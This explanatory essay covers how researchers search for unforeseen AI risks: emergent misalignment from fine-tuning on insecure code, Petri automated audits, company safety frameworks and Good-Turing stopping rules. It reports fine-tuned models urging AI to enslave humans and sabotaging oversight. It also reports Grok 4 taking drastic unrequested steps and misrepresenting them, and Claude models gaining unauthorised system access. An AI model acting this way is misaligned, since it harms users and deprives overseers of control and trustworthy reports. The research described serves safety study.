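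The testers can also be AI systems. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher describes letting copies of Anthropic's model Claude talk to one another with very little direction, then sorting the conversations by topic and mood. Nearly all the conversations moved quickly to consciousness and philosophy, then to mutual gratitude, then to something like spiritual bliss. According to The Decoder, two copies of Claude Opus 4 switched to Sanskrit after about 30 rounds and eventually stopped replying.

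Anthropic gave this "spiritual bliss" pattern its own heading in the system card, the report it published with the model in May 2025. Petri, a testing tool the company released that October, came to include scores for unprompted gratitude and for unprompted "spiritual practice or extreme awe". The pattern may be harmless, but it began as a surprise and became a named category that anyone can now measure. It's hard to imagine a panel of experts proposing it beforehand.

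Software can help with the sorting. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) used it to understand 81,000 transcripts of AI models testing other models. A small model summarised each transcript in a paragraph, and software grouped similar summaries into clusters that became 14 named types. The same method would work on odd behaviour by the models under test, though it might miss the rarest oddities, since a pattern in two of 81,000 transcripts could easily end up inside a much larger cluster.

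### Emergent misalignment

The best-known unplanned discovery of recent years came from a training experiment that Betley and colleagues reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, meaning they trained the models further on a small specialised dataset. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, the dataset contained 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes that the assistant did not mention to the user. The researchers then asked the models questions that had nothing to do with code.

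The models wrote that AI should enslave humans, named Hitler or Stalin as inspiring historical figures, and gave a bored user dangerous suggestions. The altered GPT-4o gave such responses to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original never did. Betley and colleagues called this emergent misalignment.

Models trained on secure code showed no misalignment, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had requested it for educational purposes. Insecure code alone was therefore not enough to cause misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it seems to have mattered. The amount of data also mattered, as models trained on only 500 different examples showed little misalignment.

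Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by chance. Before publishing, they asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various experimental results would be, and the researchers rated the real ones as highly surprising. These ratings are better evidence of what people expected than their later memories. The ratings suggest that a horizon scan with the same researchers on its panel would probably have missed the effect. The discovery also depended on asking a coding model about philosophy and history, because testing only its code would have revealed only the security holes it had been trained to write.

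Researchers at OpenAI reproduced the effect within four months. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and found broad misalignment each time. A model trained on bad car advice suggested that someone who needed money quickly rob a bank. The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a score for each answer instead of examples to copy.

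More realistic training gave milder results. Wang and colleagues found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment, in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. Further training on 200 harmless examples reversed the effect of the insecure code.

Later researchers have reported quite different rates, partly because they used different models and tests:

| Training data | Test | Misaligned answers |
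|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, Betley and colleagues | Neutral, open-ended questions | About 20% |
| Narrow medical data | 168 prompts, 8 answers each | 26.8% |
| Narrow financial data | Same | 34.5% |
| Narrow sports data | Same | 27.3% |
| Aesthetic preferences | 8 questions, 150 answers each | 5.9% of coherent answers |
| Scatological preferences | Same | 4.5% of coherent answers |

The medical, financial and sports figures come from *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026). The last two come from *Position* (2026), a critical paper that used training data with nothing malicious in it. Its rates are close to the 4% other researchers found after training a model on harmful code. *Position* concludes that harmless data can cause emergent misalignment too. The scoring may instead be partly picking up odd answers that have little to do with malice, which matters more when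 the rate is only 5%.

Researchers needed a standard test for the effect, but their tests also depend on a list, in this case a list of questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that most studies still use between fewer than ten and about fifty questions. The measured rate therefore depends heavily on which questions they ask. Two models with the same rate on Betley and colleagues' eight main questions can misbehave in different ways. The paper introduces a broader benchmark, EMERGE, 21 months after the effect was discovered.

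A fixed test can also falsely reassure developers. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common remedies can leave bad behaviour hidden until a particular context triggers it. In GPT-4o models trained partly on insecure code, prompts that resembled coding work could trigger it. A developer who ran only the original questions might conclude that the problem was gone.

Catalogs have been slower than laboratories to cover emergent misalignment. The MIT repository has no separate row for it, and the nearest is "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". A paper about emergent misalignment alone would probably be excluded under the rule against single-category documents. As with AI-driven AI research, the case for a separate row is that the danger needs its own safeguard. Customers can fine-tune a model after its developer has finished testing, and if the law requires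 tests only before release, those tests won't detect the effects of that training.

Wang and colleagues also proposed a way to catch such problems early. They used a sparse autoencoder, which separates a model's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They ranked 2.1 million features by how much each rose after the bad training, tested the top 1,000, and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled the misbehaviour. The most important one, which represented a "toxic persona", sometimes signalled misalignment before it appeared in the model's answers.

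The ranking step is promising for finding unlisted harms because it doesn't need a list of them. But Wang and colleagues then narrowed the results using a harm they had already named, keeping only the features that changed how a grader scored the model for misalignment. A feature linked to some other, unnamed problem would have been dropped. Someone could look through the rest of the 1,000 features for anything strange, but interpreting that many would take a lot of work.

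### Automated auditors and their lists

Anthropic argues that models can now behave in far more ways than researchers could test by hand. Its response is Petri, free software in which one AI model tests another. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that version 3.0 came out in May 2026, when Anthropic handed development to Meridian Labs, a non-profit. Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AI Security Institute has used it to examine whether models tend to sabotage AI research.

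A Petri audit uses two AI models to test a third. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* calls the tested model the target and the other two the auditor and the judge. A person first writes a seed, a short instruction for the auditor. One seed has the auditor play a user at the start of a manic episode, to find out whether the target supports the user's destructive plans. The auditor invents the setting and talks to the target for up to 30 turns by default. It can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. The judge then reads the whole transcript, including the abandoned branches, and scores it from 1 to 10 on multiple dimensions.

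Petri's seeds and dimensions are themselves lists. Anthropic released Petri with 111 seeds, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) announced 70 more in January, for a total of 181. The new seeds covered collusion between several agents, which the MIT repository had added as a row nine months earlier. Before the new seeds were added, anyone running Petri with its default seeds would have been unlikely to see any collusion.

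Anthropic expects a larger and more varied library of seeds to improve the odds of finding unseen failures. That is reasonable, since an auditor has some freedom to improvise and the target may do something unexpected. But every seed starts with a person imagining a situation. Anthropic advises seed writers to draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues, and catalog makers rely on much the same material.

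The dimensions are more like the rows of a coverage audit. Petri's *Scorer*, a manual page for versions before 3.0, lists 36 of them, including blackmail, sycophancy, self-preservation and encouraging a user's delusions. According to Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, version 3.0 has more than 35, and users can replace both the seeds and the dimensions. The manual warns that results from two runs can't be compared if the dimensions change between them. Revising a risk catalog between two audits of the same laws causes the same problem.

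Petri has some protection against gaps in its own lists. One dimension flags anything that "warrants attention for any reason", and another covers bizarre behaviour. These work better than an "other" row does for laws, because the judge has a record of what actually happened and can flag anything odd in it. The judge also picks out interesting moments beyond those the scores require, as Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* explains, but somebody still has to read them.

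People who read the transcripts learned things the scores alone would not have shown. In the January 2026 tests, the model Grok 4 repeatedly took drastic steps nobody had asked for and then misrepresented them when questioned. Petri scores unexpected initiative and deception separately, but Anthropic's researchers found the combination by reading. In the first round of tests, some models tried to report their employer for "wrongdoing" that was plainly harmless, such as putting sugar in candy. Anthropic took this as a sign that the models may have been following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm.

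Both findings are close to items already on the list. Whistleblowing was already one of the dimensions, and Anthropic had described it in the Claude 4 system card before Petri's release. The findings add new details about behaviours that had already been named, so they are weak evidence that automated auditors can discover a new kind of risk.

Automation is much more clearly useful once somebody has named a behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a companion tool that turns a written description of a behaviour into a set of scenarios and a detailed scoring guide. A tester who notices something odd could describe it and get a repeatable test without writing every scenario by hand.

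Lack of realism is a weakness of all these tools, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would otherwise. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) tested how well Petri transcripts pass for real use. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tools and code raised the average realism score from 4.6% to 32.8% in tests for cheating on coding tasks. Petri 3.0 has an add-on that supplies similar material.

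Automated auditors can also raise false alarms. When Rosu and Wang rewarded an auditor in training for concerning results, it learned to manufacture them. They got better results by having a judge compare pairs of investigations and by including targets without faults. But the experimenters had planted the faults that the auditor learned to find. People can only plant faults they have thought of, so success in this training is only indirect evidence that an auditor would recognise a new one.

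### What companies promise to look for

Few AI companies publicly commit to this kind of search. Stelling and colleagues, most of whom work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve company safety frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. On the criterion for identifying unknown risks, nine companies scored 0% and the other three at most 10%. Amazon and G42 suggest that red teaming may reveal novel risks, and NVIDIA mentions possible tests for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding them.

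On most subjects, a company could improve by copying its rivals, and one that adopted the best practice on every criterion would score 54% overall. For unknown risks there is almost nothing to copy, although OpenAI could return to its own earlier policy. Stelling and colleagues note that in the first version of its framework, OpenAI promised a "dedicated workstream" for adding new categories of risk and admitted that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete.

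The scores cover only published commitments, and some companies do more than they promise. Anthropic's framework, for example, did not commit the company to searching for unknown risks, yet its Claude 4 system card describes a company-wide testing exercise and the spiritual bliss conversations. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for such reports because a company can stop doing something it never promised to continue. They also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework.

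The assessment is also getting old. It covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, from May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026. Stelling and colleagues note that version 3 removed Anthropic's commitment to pause unilaterally, but they did not rescore the policy. Their near-zero scores for unknown risks therefore apply to the earlier policies and shouldn't be quoted as results for the current ones. Anyone who checks the newer texts should look for a commitment to search outside the tracked categories and a rule for when a finding becomes its own category.

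Such a commitment would also matter under California's SB 53, because a developer that never promised to search for new risks can't violate its framework by failing to search.

### Deciding when to stop

A company that did make this promise would need a way to decide when it had searched enough. One simple rule comes from Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked it out as codebreakers during the Second World War. Good published it in 1953.

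Suppose testers have made 200 findings and sorted them into types. Some types have come up many times, but 12 have come up only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next finding will be of a new type is:

types seen once / total findings = 12 / 200 = 6%

To see why this works, suppose we remove one of the 200 findings at random. Its type will be missing from the other 199 only if that type appeared once, which is true of 12 findings, or 6%. If the next finding comes from the same process, it should be of a new type about 6% of the time.

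With 12 types seen only once in 200 findings, the estimate is 6%, so the testers can expect about one new type in every 17 further findings. They might agree beforehand to stop once the estimate falls below 2%. If they reached 400 findings with 8 types seen once, the estimate would be 2%, and they would be close to stopping. They should allow for chance, because a different set of 200 findings could easily have had 9 or 15 types seen once, giving an estimate of 4.5% or 7.5%.

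The result also depends on how the testers define a type. If they decide that two of the one-off findings are the same problem, only 10 types remain that appeared once, and the estimate drops to 5% without more testing. The estimate also falls when testers share ideas, just as a capture-recapture estimate falls when catalog makers copy one another.

The estimate's most important limit is that it covers only failures the same procedure can find. Suppose all 200 findings came from English conversations between one person and one model. A failure that occurs only in Swahili, or only when thirty agents trade with one another, could not have appeared, so it doesn't affect the 6%. The testers could continue until the estimate reached zero and still know nothing about either failure. Similarly, a low estimate from tests using Petri's original seeds would have given no reassurance about collusion.

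The estimate also doesn't measure how serious the next new type will be. A team might reasonably stop at 2% when testing a homework helper but continue well past that for an agent with access to a hospital's computers. The estimate applies to one version of one system, so testers can't assume it still holds after an update.

### What testers can and cannot reach

Open-ended red teaming produces evidence that a panel can't. A panel can argue that a model might learn general malice from bad code, but Betley and colleagues could show the model's answers, and others could repeat the experiment. Such evidence makes it easier to persuade a sceptical developer or regulator and to check whether a remedy works.

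Evidence of a hazard doesn't guarantee a good response. In OpenAI's sycophancy case, some testers had sensed a problem before release. A more serious example came in July 2026, when Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two tendencies in the models: motivated reasoning, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic's testers had found both tendencies, and the company had described them in system cards, before the incidents happened.

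Red teamers also need a system to test, so nobody can red team capabilities that no model has yet. Outsiders usually have to wait until a developer releases a model or invites them to test it, so for unreleased models they depend on what the company finds and chooses to publish. This seriously limits outside testing for hazards from AI-driven AI research.

Even with full access, testers find some kinds of failure far more easily than others. They usually test one model in conversation, which suits the search for deception or dangerous advice. Ziosi and colleagues point out that a frontier system's capabilities also depend on its context, connected tools and surrounding software. Testers can recreate some of these conditions in a laboratory. For example, running a few agents in a simulated market might reveal collusion. But it is hard to simulate thousands of companies using agents from different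 developers, each agent with its own instructions.

Slow social harms are even harder to find. Junior lawyers could lose the skill of drafting contracts even if every conversation in which an AI drafts one for them deserves a good score. To find the harm, somebody would have to test the lawyers instead of the model, repeatedly over several years.
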